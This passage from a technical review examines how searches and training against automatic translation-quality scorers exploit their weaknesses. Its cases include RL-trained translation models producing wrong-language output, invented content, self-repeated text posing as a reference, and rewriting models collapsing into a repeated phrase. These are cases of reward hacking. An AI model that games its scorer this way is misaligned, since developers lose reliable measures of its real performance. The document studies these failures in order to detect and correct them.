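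MetricX was perfectly consistent on the repeated translation, but a scorer can be consistent and wrong. *Hy-MT3* introduces TransRubric, in which language models check a translation against a list of criteria. Over ten runs, its scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of only 3.3 points. *Hy-MT3* also tests how often TransRubric picks the same translation from a pair as experts who had revised the annotators' scores. Its choices matched the experts' on 59.9% of the pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator.

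Similarity between the texts matters as well as their spread. Similarity could explain why MT-breaker, without seed texts, did about 11 points worse when the rewriting model could see the scores. The difference in variance is too small to explain that gap.

The formula assumes that the ten texts are independent. If the scores within a run have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the expected minimum becomes

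$$\mu - 1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho$ were about 0.6 when the model has access to the scores and zero when it doesn't, that would explain the whole gap. Zouhar and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but a high value is plausible when the model is prompted to keep revising its lowest-scoring text.

### Goodhart's law

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them.

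*Regressional* Goodhart, the effect calculated above, occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. This form seems the easiest to deal with because probability theory gives the correction, which here is to multiply the standardised score by $r$.

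*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when the search goes beyond the range in which the correlation held, and $r$ itself changes. *Embedded Agency* compares the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change suddenly.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to score other models' outputs, illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a scorer may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In translation, a scorer might learn to associate rare words with low ratings. A search that inserts rare words would then lower the score even when the system translates them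 correctly.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes *adversarial* Goodhart as the case where an adversary tries to game the measure. The name is a little confusing here, because machine-learning researchers call almost any input designed to make a model fail "adversarial", which would cover all the searches that rewrite texts. A program that follows a gradient isn't trying to deceive anyone. A language model that sees the scores and is told to lower them is a closer fit, but in MT-breaker, seeing the scores didn't help the model lower them any further, so there is no sign that it was exploiting them.

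### Where the normal model stops

Multiplying by $r$ works only if $r$ was measured on texts like those the search ends up with. Random sampling from an existing collection meets this condition, but rewriting may not. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model rate how natural their English texts sounded, from 0 to 100. The seed texts averaged 92.9, MT-breaker's rewrites of them 82.7, and the texts it produced without a seed 29.8. The last group also used much rarer words and more complex sentences. A correlation that WMT measured on ordinary news and social media posts is weak evidence of how well a scorer judges such texts.

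If the correlation dropped to 0.1, the lowest of 1,000 scores would correspond to a true quality of only −0.32. The lowest of ten scores with $r = 0.4$ corresponds to −0.62, which is a worse translation. A search that optimises harder can therefore find a milder failure if it reaches texts that the scorer rates less accurately.

There are hints that metrics' agreement with human raters changes when the texts get harder. WMT deliberately chose difficult texts for 2025, and in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) surprisingly found that chrF, which only counts shared sequences of characters, agreed with human raters on single segments better than trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX. The segments were also longer and the languages more varied than before, so the difficulty of the texts is only one possible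 explanation. In 2026 the best language-model scorers did much better than chrF, but chrF still beat xCOMET and CometKiwi.

The exaggeration also depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values. For a search, the top values are the lowest scores, so with such errors, a lower score would be a sign of a better translation below a certain point.

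Translation scores usually have a floor, which limits the size of their errors, but a few badly misjudged texts are enough to produce a similar reversal. Suppose that one text in 1,000 gets a score of −5 regardless of how good its translation is, and that these translations are of average quality. All other texts follow the normal model with $r = 0.4$.

| Texts drawn | Chance of drawing a misjudged text | Expected lowest score | Expected true quality | True quality if no texts were misjudged |
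|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | −1.57 | −0.61 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 10% | −2.75 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −4.35 | −0.48 | −1.30 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | −5.00 | 0.00 | −1.54 |

The score falls with each row of the table, so the search keeps improving by its own measure. But the translations it finds get worse only up to about 100 draws, and then get better again. With 10,000 draws, the search almost always returns an ordinary translation with a very low score.

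A standard test set would probably not reveal the problem. The misjudged texts lower the scorer's overall correlation with true quality only from 0.40 to 0.39, and a test set of 1,000 texts would contain one of them on average.

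## What weaknesses in the scorers can optimisation exploit?

The misjudged texts in that example are invented, but researchers have found real ones. Most of their experiments keep the source text fixed and change the translation, either by making small edits or by training a translation system to get higher scores. Some bad translations get high scores, and some acceptable or slightly damaged ones lose too many points. A search over source texts can exploit only undeserved low scores, which researchers have studied less. Undeserved high scores are still informative because they show which features of a text affect a scorer's output.

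### Errors that barely lower the score

Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, edited 3,550 machine translations that professional translators had rated highly and measured how far the quality estimation scores fell. The translations were into English from five languages. Six kinds of edit, such as removing punctuation or changing capital letters, preserved the meaning. Eight others changed it, for example by deleting "not", dropping a content word or replacing the whole translation with a copy of the source.

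The strongest of their five scorers was MonoTransQuest, which passes the source and the translation through a multilingual language model together, as CometKiwi does. Its average scores were sensible. For Russian, the mean score was 0.81 before any edits, 0.78 after harmless ones and 0.66 after harmful ones. But some serious errors barely changed the score. One Russian news item reports that a man named Blackwood "had not intended to offend Buddhism" when he posted an image.

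| Change to the English translation | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.83 |
| "had not intended" becomes "had intended" | 0.82 |
| the word "December" disappears | 0.82 |
| "widespread outrage" becomes "widespread Ferris" | 0.80 |
| the Russian source replaces the translation | 0.83 |

In a Romanian example, replacing the punctuation marks with random ones lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69, 12 times the drop from reversing what Blackwood said. These are single sentences, but the averages show the same problem, with deleted negations lowering scores about as much as the harmless edits did.

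Dropped negations are rare in ordinary machine translations, so a scorer can miss them and still correlate well with human ratings. Kanojia and colleagues explain the high scores for copied source sentences differently. A multilingual language model represents two copies of a Russian sentence as equivalent, so the scorer rates the copy as a good translation unless its training included copies with low ratings. OpenKiwi, a weaker scorer with separate vocabularies for the two languages, did penalise copies for Sinhala and Nepali.

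Newer scorers don't all share this fault. The WMT25 organisers used the larger CometKiwi model, which scored copies of the source far below professional translations. MetricX-24 and xCOMET do less well on a similar test, described below.

### Evolving nonsense

Preset edits can reveal only the faults that researchers thought to test. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, instead used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through selection and random change:

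1. A Czech-to-English system writes 40 translations of a sentence, and the program makes 50 copies of each, for a population of 2,000.
2. The guiding metric scores them all. The program repeatedly compares three translations and keeps the best as a parent.
3. One pair of parents in ten swaps endings at a random point.
4. Each word has a small chance of changing into a random word from an English word list. Insertions and deletions are ten times rarer.
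5. The new population goes back to step 2, for 300 generations in total.

They then checked the winner with a held-out metric, UniTE. Let $O$ be the guiding score and $H$ the held-out score, with "init" for the translation system's own output and "ga" for the evolved translation. The result counts as an adversarial example if

$$O_{\text{ga}} > O_{\text{init}} + 0.001 \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{ga}} < H_{\text{init}} - 0.001$$

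The table shows how often the guiding score went up while the held-out score went down across 150 sentences.

| Guiding metric | Guiding score rose | Guiding score rose and held-out score fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET without a reference | 148 | 142 (95%) |
| COMET with a reference | 128 | 57 (38%) |
| BLEU | 150 | 113 (75%) |

Both COMET models date from 2020. Earlier tests had found that they agree with human ratings about equally well on ordinary translations, so those results gave no indication of the difference in the table.

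The margin is only 0.001, so some of the 57 and 142 cases may be trivial, and the averages are more convincing. The system's original translations averaged 0.30 on UniTE. Evolving them against COMET raised the average to 0.47 with a reference and lowered it to −0.33 without one. The reference contains the right words, so rewarding matches with it tends to move the search towards a correct translation. Without it, very little keeps the search from moving away.

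No human raters checked the results, and Jon and Bojar acknowledge that the held-out metric may share weaknesses with the guiding ones. But many of the errors are obvious without a rater. "Model was killed by chef" evolved into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", and its reference-free score rose from 0.28 to 0.64. "He said he felt an adrenaline rush" became "Manilius nunks demised he felt adrenaline", and its score rose from 0.61 to 0.85. The reference-based model made milder mistakes of the same kind, such as giving a higher score to a translation that changed the location of a bike tour from Moravia to Christiania.

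The reference-free model gave higher scores to rare words, invented names and sentences without punctuation. If anything, a scorer like this would cause a search that fills its texts with rare words to miss failures, at least when those words carry over into the translation. The experiment provides little evidence about how MetricX-24 or a prompted Gemini model would perform under the same attack.

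### Training against a scorer

The genetic algorithm changes one translation at a time, whereas training a system to raise its scores changes how it translates everything. A fault that affects a few sentences at first can therefore spread to nearly all of them.

Metrics that use a reference can also be exploited. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English-to-German system to score well on BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference. The system ended up producing much the same German hotel review whatever the English text was about. The two most common versions made up over a third of its output on a test set of 3,003 sentences. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was just "123". BLEU, meanwhile, dropped to zero. Yan and colleagues trace the fault partly to the training data, which contained many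 similar hotel reviews.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found a similar problem with reference-free scorers. Their translation system generated eight candidates for each source text and was trained on the one that scored highest. When the scorer was an early reference-free COMET model, its scores kept rising in three of the four set-ups while BLEURT scores fell.

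One example is a short Chinese heading that means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". The correct English translation earned a reward of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, starting with "Always drink responsibly", earned 5.60, and a German translation earned 4.58 although the target language was English. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon early in training but later became much more common.

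A held-out metric can also fail to detect gaming. In their worst run, He et al. trained NLLB on Ukrainian paired with English and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while its reference-based COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. The outputs contained severe wrong-language errors, which the COMET model used in training and the reference-based one probably both failed to penalise because they are built so similarly.

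To remedy this, they rejected any candidate in the wrong language or with an abnormal ratio of translation length to source length. This brought the BLEURT average to 65.9, above its starting value, but the check can't catch invented content of a plausible length. In a separate set-up with the language model LLaMA 2, professional translators judged the system's output at least as good as before training in 92.5% of comparisons from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English.

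### The same faults in newer scorers

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found several of these faults in MetricX-24 and xCOMET too. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes how the developers had already tried to correct some known weaknesses by adding artificial training examples of errors that the previous version commonly missed.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is an English sentence about making gymnastics safe, which the system was supposed to translate into Chinese. They report MetricX scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

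| Output | What is wrong | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | wrong language | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | not a translation | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an extra clause about training and competing without worry | over-translation | −2.05 |
| Chinese translation followed by a copy of itself | self-made reference | −2.91 |

A single major error should lose 5 points, but none of these loses that much. xCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9 out of 100.

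The last fault is new and arises because MetricX-24 and xCOMET receive all their input, including any reference, as one string. If a translation repeats itself, the scorer can treat the second copy as a reference that the first matches perfectly. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat its translation in 100% of its outputs, but larger models did not.

Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, to maximise MetricX-24 scores across many language pairs. They used GRPO, which Zogaj and colleagues had used to rewrite source texts.

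| Training reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX-24 alone | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX-24 and a language check | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| MetricX-24, a language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 |
| reference translations, for comparison | 0% | 62.0 |

MetricX-24's input does not name the target language, so the metric cannot directly penalise fluent output in the wrong language. The language check fixes this, but the translations are still about 27% longer than the references. Average length is only a rough sign of over- and under-translation, because long and short outputs can cancel out. Liu and colleagues do not report a separate rate for paraphrases of the source.

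Word alignment deals with added and missing content. An embedding model matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If it finds $a$ matches between a source of $m$ tokens and a translation of $n$ tokens, the alignment score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \mathrm{MetricX} + 20F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

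Suppose the source and translation each have 20 tokens, and 18 of them match. Then $F$ is 0.9, which adds 18 points. If the system pads the translation to 40 tokens without creating new matches, $F$ falls to 0.6 and adds only 12 points. $F$ also falls to 0.6 if the system leaves out half of the content, producing a translation of 10 tokens with 9 matches. Either way the system loses 6 points, slightly more than MetricX should deduct for a major error.

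Copying words from the source can inflate a word-alignment score, because the copied words match perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore remove passages in other languages before calculating the score.

The full reward gave the best results on a version of BLEU, which compares translations with references. Averaged over translations from a set of representative languages, the score was 15.7 for the original model, 1.5 after training on MetricX-24 alone, 12.4 with the language check added, and 18.1 with word alignment added as well. xCOMET, also run with references, did not reflect the improvement from word alignment, giving 70.8 without it and 70.3 with it. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human raters preferred the final model in 42% of comparisons and the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the final model in 51% and the original in 10%.

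Most of this evidence shows only that an optimiser can produce bad translations that score well. A search over source texts doesn't retrain the translation system, so it can't teach the system to answer in Korean or write hotel reviews. It may still find a text that the system copies or translates into the wrong language, and a scorer with these faults would miss that obvious failure.

How errors spread is more relevant to Zogaj and colleagues' rewriting model, which learns from a scorer in the same way but with the sign reversed.

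### Penalties that are too large

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for undeserved low scores and had people check them. They tested BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, all using reference translations. They took about 19,000 German-to-English translations from WMT's 2012, 2017 and 2022 evaluations and used four attack programs to make small changes to the English, replacing, inserting or deleting words or altering individual characters.

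An edit qualified if it lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less fluent, as measured by GPT-2's perplexity. The programs found 102,176 such edits, but their success rates depended heavily on the metric. CLARE, a program that uses a language model to fill in replacement words, succeeded on about 99% of translations with BLEURT and 20% with COMET. COMET was more sensitive to deletions, which succeeded on about half of translations.

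Human raters then judged how well 2,800 of the edited translations, and the originals, preserved the meaning of the reference. Huang and Baldwin found that in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, year and attack, the metric's scores fell significantly further than the human ratings. For example, when an edit changed "pot" to "casserole" in "I don't have an oven, just a large pot", COMET's score dropped by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95.

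The raters agreed that the casserole version was worse, so the penalty was exaggerated but not a complete false alarm. Some exaggeration was also inevitable because Huang and Baldwin kept only edits with large metric drops. Regression to the mean implies that the human drops would be smaller even if the metrics were not generally harsh. With a correlation of 0.4, a metric drop of 2.44 corresponds to an expected human drop of 0.98, almost exactly what the raters gave.

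The 25 out of 36 therefore reflects deliberate selection for low scores, which a search over source texts also does, and doesn't show that the metrics penalise ordinary damage too heavily. Unlike such a search, the experiment used references, covered one language pair and edited the translation. It also predates MetricX-24 and today's prompted scorers, whose training may well have made them less sensitive to a single changed word.

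The metrics' agreement with human raters fell most on the 2022 translations, which were the best to begin with, and this is worrying for any search that tests good translation systems. For COMET, the two most effective attacks lowered the correlation by more than 0.4. COMET and BLEURT were trained on ratings of earlier, weaker systems, so Huang and Baldwin suspect that the training data contained few very good translations with one small flaw.

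### Long texts

A bias directly affects a search over source texts if it changes the score between texts whose translations are equally good. The clearest known example is length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took English documents with high-quality human translations in ten languages. They scored the first segment of each document, about one or two sentences, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Every added segment came with a good translation, so the score should have stayed about the same.

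All six scorers gave five segments a lower average score than one segment in every language. The table shows the drops on a scale of 0 to 100. AutoMQM prompts a language model to list the errors in a translation, following MQM, then adds up the penalties.

| Scorer | Smallest drop in any language | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| AutoMQM, fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
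| AutoMQM, prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| AutoMQM, prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| AutoMQM, prompted Qwen3 8B | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the translations as free of errors, which is a little optimistic. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so if one in ten added segments contained one, the four extra segments would lower the score by 1.6 points on average, enough to explain the smallest drops. A drop of 8 points would require a minor error in half of the added segments, which is unlikely in translations that professionals had already revised.

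MetricX-24's bias against long translations seems to come from its training data, which contains few long, error-free translations, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a version to predict errors per unit of length. That version was less biased on texts of more than three segments, and its agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the standard version's. Giving the scorer a reference translation also reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

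If the drop is roughly even across segments, a rewrite that doubles the length of a one-segment text would lose 1 to 2 MetricX points for length alone. MT-breaker's rewrites lowered the MetricX score by 10.5 points, so length could explain only a small part of that unless the texts grew several times longer. In the topic search, the length bias probably raised scores, because the passages were shorter than the WMT texts, yet the hardest legal topics still scored much worse.

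Length has a different effect when a scorer compares two translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX-24 scored the shorter translation better in 56% of the pairs translated from English, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer one better in 59%. This matters when a developer chooses among translations of one text, but much less in a search that compares different source texts.

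### Unfamiliar subjects and new words

Searches also move into subjects and vocabulary that may be rare in a scorer's training data. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) reports that metrics trained on human ratings lost substantially more of their agreement with people than metrics without such training when moved from WMT's usual texts to biomedical ones. The same problem could arise in a search that ends up in law or medicine. Lower agreement makes low scores less trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether the scorer is too harsh or too lenient on those texts. Prompted language models not trained on translation ratings may avoid this weakness.

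Scorers seem to overrate translations of text that contains new words. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) tests how language models handle neologisms, and reports that translation systems did 43% worse with them. CometKiwi's scores nevertheless stayed high. It gave DeepL the highest score, 0.807, while human raters ranked Bing first. CometKiwi's rank correlation with human ratings of individual sentences was 0.491, compared with 0.629 on five language pairs from WMT's 2023 evaluation, though the two sets of texts differ in more than their vocabulary. A search that inserted neologisms would therefore produce real failures, but the scorer would miss many of them. The scorers in this test were from 2022 and 2023, and the training data of newer models will include many of the same words.

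### Scores that depend on the source alone

A search over source texts controls the source but not the translation, so it could most directly exploit a scorer whose scores depend little on the translation. According to Kanojia and colleagues, Sun, Guzmán and Specia found in 2020 that scorers could do very well on the standard datasets using only the source or only the translation. Certain words also tended to occur with high or low ratings.

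Judging by the source is partly legitimate, since difficult texts get worse translations on average. But it exposes the scorer to the causal form of Goodhart's law. Kalikman and colleagues' sentence about the odd old man at the market may be an example.

CometKiwi also receives the translation, but may gain little from it when the source texts differ, since it did no better than Sentinel across texts in Dilanni and Deutsch's data. xCOMET and MetricX-24 did better than both, so newer scorers can make more use of the translation.

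## Have searches over source texts gamed their scorers?

Some searches probably have gamed their scorers. When MetricX guided the topic search, MetricX scores got steadily worse, but GEMBA rated the same translations better than those at the start of the search. A rewriting model trained on Sentinel produced a similar result.

The automatic evidence comes from held-out metrics, which are scorers that the search did not use. We need to know how far such a metric should move. Suppose that the guiding metric and the held-out metric have a correlation of $\rho$ across texts, and that the search lowers the guiding score by $g$ standard deviations. The held-out score should then fall by about

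$$\rho\,g$$

If each metric has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality and their errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A fall of three standard deviations on the guiding metric would then come with a fall of about half a standard deviation on the held-out metric. Regression to the mean therefore explains a much smaller change on the held-out metric, but not a change in the opposite direction.

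### MetricX and GEMBA as guides

In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, a revision of their topic-search paper, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared searches guided by MetricX alone, GEMBA alone, and the average of the two. The table shows the difficulty of the selected topics according to each scorer. Higher numbers mean worse translations.

| Samples | MetricX as guide: MetricX | MetricX as guide: GEMBA | GEMBA as guide: MetricX | GEMBA as guide: GEMBA | Both as guide: MetricX | Both as guide: GEMBA |
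|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the search | 3.56 | 8.03 | 3.56 | 8.03 | 3.56 | 8.03 |
| 2,000 | 17.3 | 6.47 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| 6,000 | 19.8 | 5.86 | 12.7 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| 20,000 | 20.1 | 5.74 | 12.7 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 18.0 |

When MetricX guided the search, difficulty rose from 3.56 to 20.1 on MetricX but fell from 8.03 to 5.74 on GEMBA. By GEMBA's scores, the search moved towards topics that are easier than usual. If MetricX had only been noisy, the GEMBA score should have stayed near 8 or risen a little. Xu and colleagues conclude that the search exploited artifacts specific to MetricX.

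When GEMBA guided the search, it led to topics that were harder according to both scorers. The MetricX score rose by 9.1 points, more than half of the 16.5-point rise when MetricX was the guide. GEMBA's mistakes alone could not produce this unless MetricX made many of the same ones.

Some of the failures from the GEMBA-guided search are also obvious mistranslations. One English passage explains battery, which in law means harmful or offensive physical contact. The Chinese translation uses the word for an electric battery, and GEMBA gave it 15 out of 100. Another passage is about removal, the transfer of a case from a state court to a federal one. The German translation calls it *Abschiebung*, which means deportation, and GEMBA gave it 25. These are a few selected examples, but GEMBA was right to score them low.

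The paper's main text reports that MetricX rose from 8.03 to 12.7 in the GEMBA-guided run, but the table's caption gives the starting values as 8.03 for GEMBA and 3.56 for MetricX. The caption is probably right, since it lists both values side by side. MetricX therefore probably rose by 9.1 points, or by 4.7 if the main text is correct.

The scale is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues define difficulty from 0 to 100 but don't say whether they rescaled MetricX, which normally runs from 0 to 25. If they did, a difficulty of 20.1 means that MetricX gave the translations about 80, while GEMBA gave them 94. If they didn't, translations of ordinary web passages got close to the worst possible score, which is hard to believe because a Korean translation offered as Chinese lost only 2.4 points on the original scale in Liu and colleagues' example. Xu and colleagues therefore probably rescaled the scores,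 as Zouhar and colleagues did for MT-breaker. The choice of scale affects the size of the disagreement between the metrics but not the directions in the table.

### Which scorer is right?

The disagreement in the MetricX-guided run can't show which scorer is wrong. MetricX may have given low scores to good translations, or it may have detected real failures that GEMBA missed. The second explanation is plausible because GEMBA ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also produced a third of the translations.

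The other run is also inconclusive. If MetricX detects every failure GEMBA does, plus another kind that GEMBA misses, a GEMBA-guided search would raise both scores and a MetricX-guided search might raise only the MetricX score, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Gaming of MetricX still seems likelier, because GEMBA's rating improved rather than staying the same. But Xu and colleagues give no examples from the MetricX-guided run, and a bilingual reader could probably have settled the question with a few dozen.

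They also argue that the difficulty is real because it carries over between translation systems. The ten hardest topics for one system ranked between 10th and 48th on average for another, out of about 3,200. Between target languages, the averages ranged from 20th to 345th. The agreement between systems shows that the search hadn't simply found the quirks of one of them. It is much weaker evidence that the scorer is accurate, because GEMBA produced all of these rankings. If GEMBA scores translations of a certain kind of source text too low, it will do so whichever system translates the text, and the topic will look difficult for all of them.

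A replication with an open model is more informative. Gemma 3 27B wrote the topics, extracted the passages and guided the search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the ten selected topics. After 10,000 samples, Gemini rated their difficulty at 22.1, compared with 12.3 for topics from a random search. So a search guided by one language model found topics that another also rated as difficult. However, Google developed both models, and both used the same scoring prompt, so they may make the same mistakes.

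### Lucky samples in the topic search

The topic search is also a real example of the exaggeration that comes from picking extreme scores. Xu and colleagues compared each strategy's estimated difficulty for its ten chosen topics with the value over the full set of texts.

| Strategy | Samples | Estimated difficulty | Difficulty over the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random topics | 3,000 | 40.1 | 15.1 |
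| Random topics | 6,000 | 35.8 | 16.6 |
| ε-greedy | 1,000 | 16.9 | 13.3 |
| ε-greedy | 3,000 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| ε-greedy | 6,000 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

After 3,000 random samples, most topics have one text or none, and the ten that look hardest are mainly those with one unusually low score. More than half of their apparent difficulty disappears when GEMBA scores more texts on those topics. The ε-greedy strategy corrects most of these flukes by itself because it returns to topics that look hard.

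The search's estimate eventually matches the full-set value to two decimal places. The full-set value is an average over 25 texts from each of the search's ten topics, so the two would match if the search had drawn all of those texts by then. The match is also no evidence against consistent mistakes by GEMBA, because GEMBA supplied the scores for both columns.

### Combining the guides, or stopping early

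One of two remedies Xu and colleagues propose is to average scorers that are built differently, so that a text has to score badly on both. Their combined run reached 15.3 on MetricX and 18.0 on GEMBA, which is 71% of the MetricX gain from the search guided by MetricX alone and 64% of the GEMBA gain from the search guided by GEMBA alone. The GEMBA score also no longer fell.

They call the combined run the best trade-off, which is debatable. The plain average of the two final difficulties is 16.7 for the combined run and 18.2 for the run guided by GEMBA alone. A search that maximizes this average shouldn't score lower on it than a search that uses only one of the two metrics. The combined search may have got stuck, as its results stay the same from 6,000 samples to 20,000. It beats both other runs only if one MetricX point counts for roughly 2.2 to 2.5 GEMBA points. Averaging clearly helped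 compared with MetricX alone, but there is no sign here that it improved on GEMBA alone.

The other remedy is early stopping, in which the search is guided by GEMBA but stops when MetricX no longer improves. The GEMBA-guided run would have stopped at about 6,000 samples, when MetricX had reached 12.7. This would have avoided the remaining 14,000 samples, which added only 0.4 points on GEMBA.

Early stopping would not have prevented any visible gaming in that run, though, because MetricX never fell. The run guided by MetricX was the one that needed a safeguard, and there GEMBA was already below its starting value at the first checkpoint. Early stopping would have signalled the problem but left the search with nothing better than its starting topics. A scorer used to decide when to stop also influences the results, so it is no longer a fully independent check on them.

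### A rewriting model trained on Sentinel

Zogaj and colleagues tested each of their rewriting models on the scorers that had not been used to train it. The table shows the averages for the WMT25 texts. RIX measures reading difficulty by the number of words per sentence that have seven or more letters.

| Texts | Sentinel | CometKiwi, average | RIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.56 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
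| Rewritten by the untrained model | −1.62 | 0.64 | 7.4 |
| Rewritten by the model trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 21.6 |
| Rewritten by the model trained on CometKiwi for both systems | −1.95 | 0.48 | 2.5 |

Training on Sentinel lowered the Sentinel score from −1.56 to −2.01, but the translations scored slightly higher on CometKiwi than those of the original texts. RIX rose sixfold while the texts grew only from 120 to 127 words on average, which means the model was mostly joining sentences. Zogaj and colleagues report that it began writing single, very long sentences early in training.

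One of the originals starts with "I am a tweakment holdout", where a tweakment is a minor cosmetic treatment. The rewrite merges the original's three sentences into one and changes the opening to "I'm a die-hard holdout", which removes the word that a translation system would be most likely to get wrong. Sentinel's score nevertheless fell from −0.76 to −1.54, while the average CometKiwi score rose from 0.56 to 0.64. In the other three examples, the average CometKiwi score rose slightly for one and fell for two.

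This looks like causal Goodhart. Long sentences often go with low human ratings, so Sentinel may have learned to associate the two, and the rewriting model then produced long sentences whether or not they caused errors. Sentinel is particularly open to this because, according to Proietti and colleagues, its developers trained the original version specifically to learn spurious correlations between source texts and quality scores.

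CometKiwi's scores might still be the wrong ones. The translation systems could also have affected the result, since NLLB and Helsinki were built mainly for single sentences and sometimes omit part of a longer passage. Joining everything into one sentence might really improve the translations by making such omissions less likely, but only for systems of this kind. The long sentences might be harder for a language model that handles whole documents.

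It is also unclear which version of Sentinel Zogaj and colleagues used. Their paper lists the checkpoint as "sentinel-ref-mqm". In Sentinel's naming scheme, "ref" marks a version that scores reference translations by themselves, and "src" marks the one that scores source texts. The listing may be a mistake. If not, they trained their model against a scorer intended for a different kind of text, and the result is weaker evidence about difficulty estimators in general.

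The models trained on CometKiwi did lower Sentinel scores too. The one trained on the average for both systems lowered Sentinel from −1.56 to −1.95, 87% of the drop achieved by training on Sentinel itself. Long sentences can't explain this, because the model's texts had a lower RIX than the originals. On WMT24, which was not in its training data, the model lowered CometKiwi from 0.74 to 0.54 and Sentinel from −0.54 to −1.21. It is therefore unlikely that the models only gamed CometKiwi. The two scorers may still share a bias, since both learned from WMT's human ratings and might associate slang with bad translations.

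As in the topic search, the results depend on which scorer guides the search. CometKiwi and GEMBA receive the translation, whereas Sentinel doesn't. But MetricX also receives it, so access to the translation evidently doesn't determine the result on its own.

There is a little evidence that MT-breaker's scores fell because of the translations. Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of MetricX that receives only the source text. When MT-breaker rewrote the seed texts, the ordinary MetricX score fell from 87.3 to 76.8, and the source-only score fell from 94.5 to 92.0. The two falls would probably be more alike if MetricX had mainly been reacting to odd English. However, part of the difference may arise because a source-only model tends to predict scores close to the average.

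### Collapse into a single phrase

The model trained on CometKiwi's average scores went wrong later in training. Zogaj and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words after reducing each word to its dictionary form. In the original texts, the most frequent pair on their list was "go to", with 29 occurrences. After 3,500 training steps, it was "high high", with 1,965, followed by "high stake", with 242.

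A text about Guinness shows how this happened. The averages below are for the NLLB and Helsinki translations.

| Training step | What the text says | CometKiwi, average | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | Guinness "loses its cool" | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | its mystique "starts to lose its fizz" | 0.60 | −0.81 |
| 2,000 | it "gets its mojo whacked" | 0.50 | −0.95 |
| 2,500 | it "goes flat", followed by a high-five | 0.36 | −0.89 |
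| 3,000 | "high-five", seven times | 0.27 | −0.17 |

The last version has the lowest score from CometKiwi, the guiding metric, so by that metric it is the greatest success. Scores from Sentinel, the held-out metric, indicate that the same version is much easier than the one before, so the two metrics again moved in opposite directions.

The reward had four parts that were supposed to prevent this, but they didn't. The difficulty part is 5 × (0.57 − 0.495) = 0.38 for the version at step 2,000 and 5 × (0.57 − 0.265) = 1.53 for the seven high-fives, a gain of 1.15. Losing the original meaning lowers the reward by at most 0.8, so the repeated phrase still scores higher unless the grammar and length parts take away another 0.35. The heavy length penalty doesn't apply, because seven high-fives in place of 13 words are just over half the original length.

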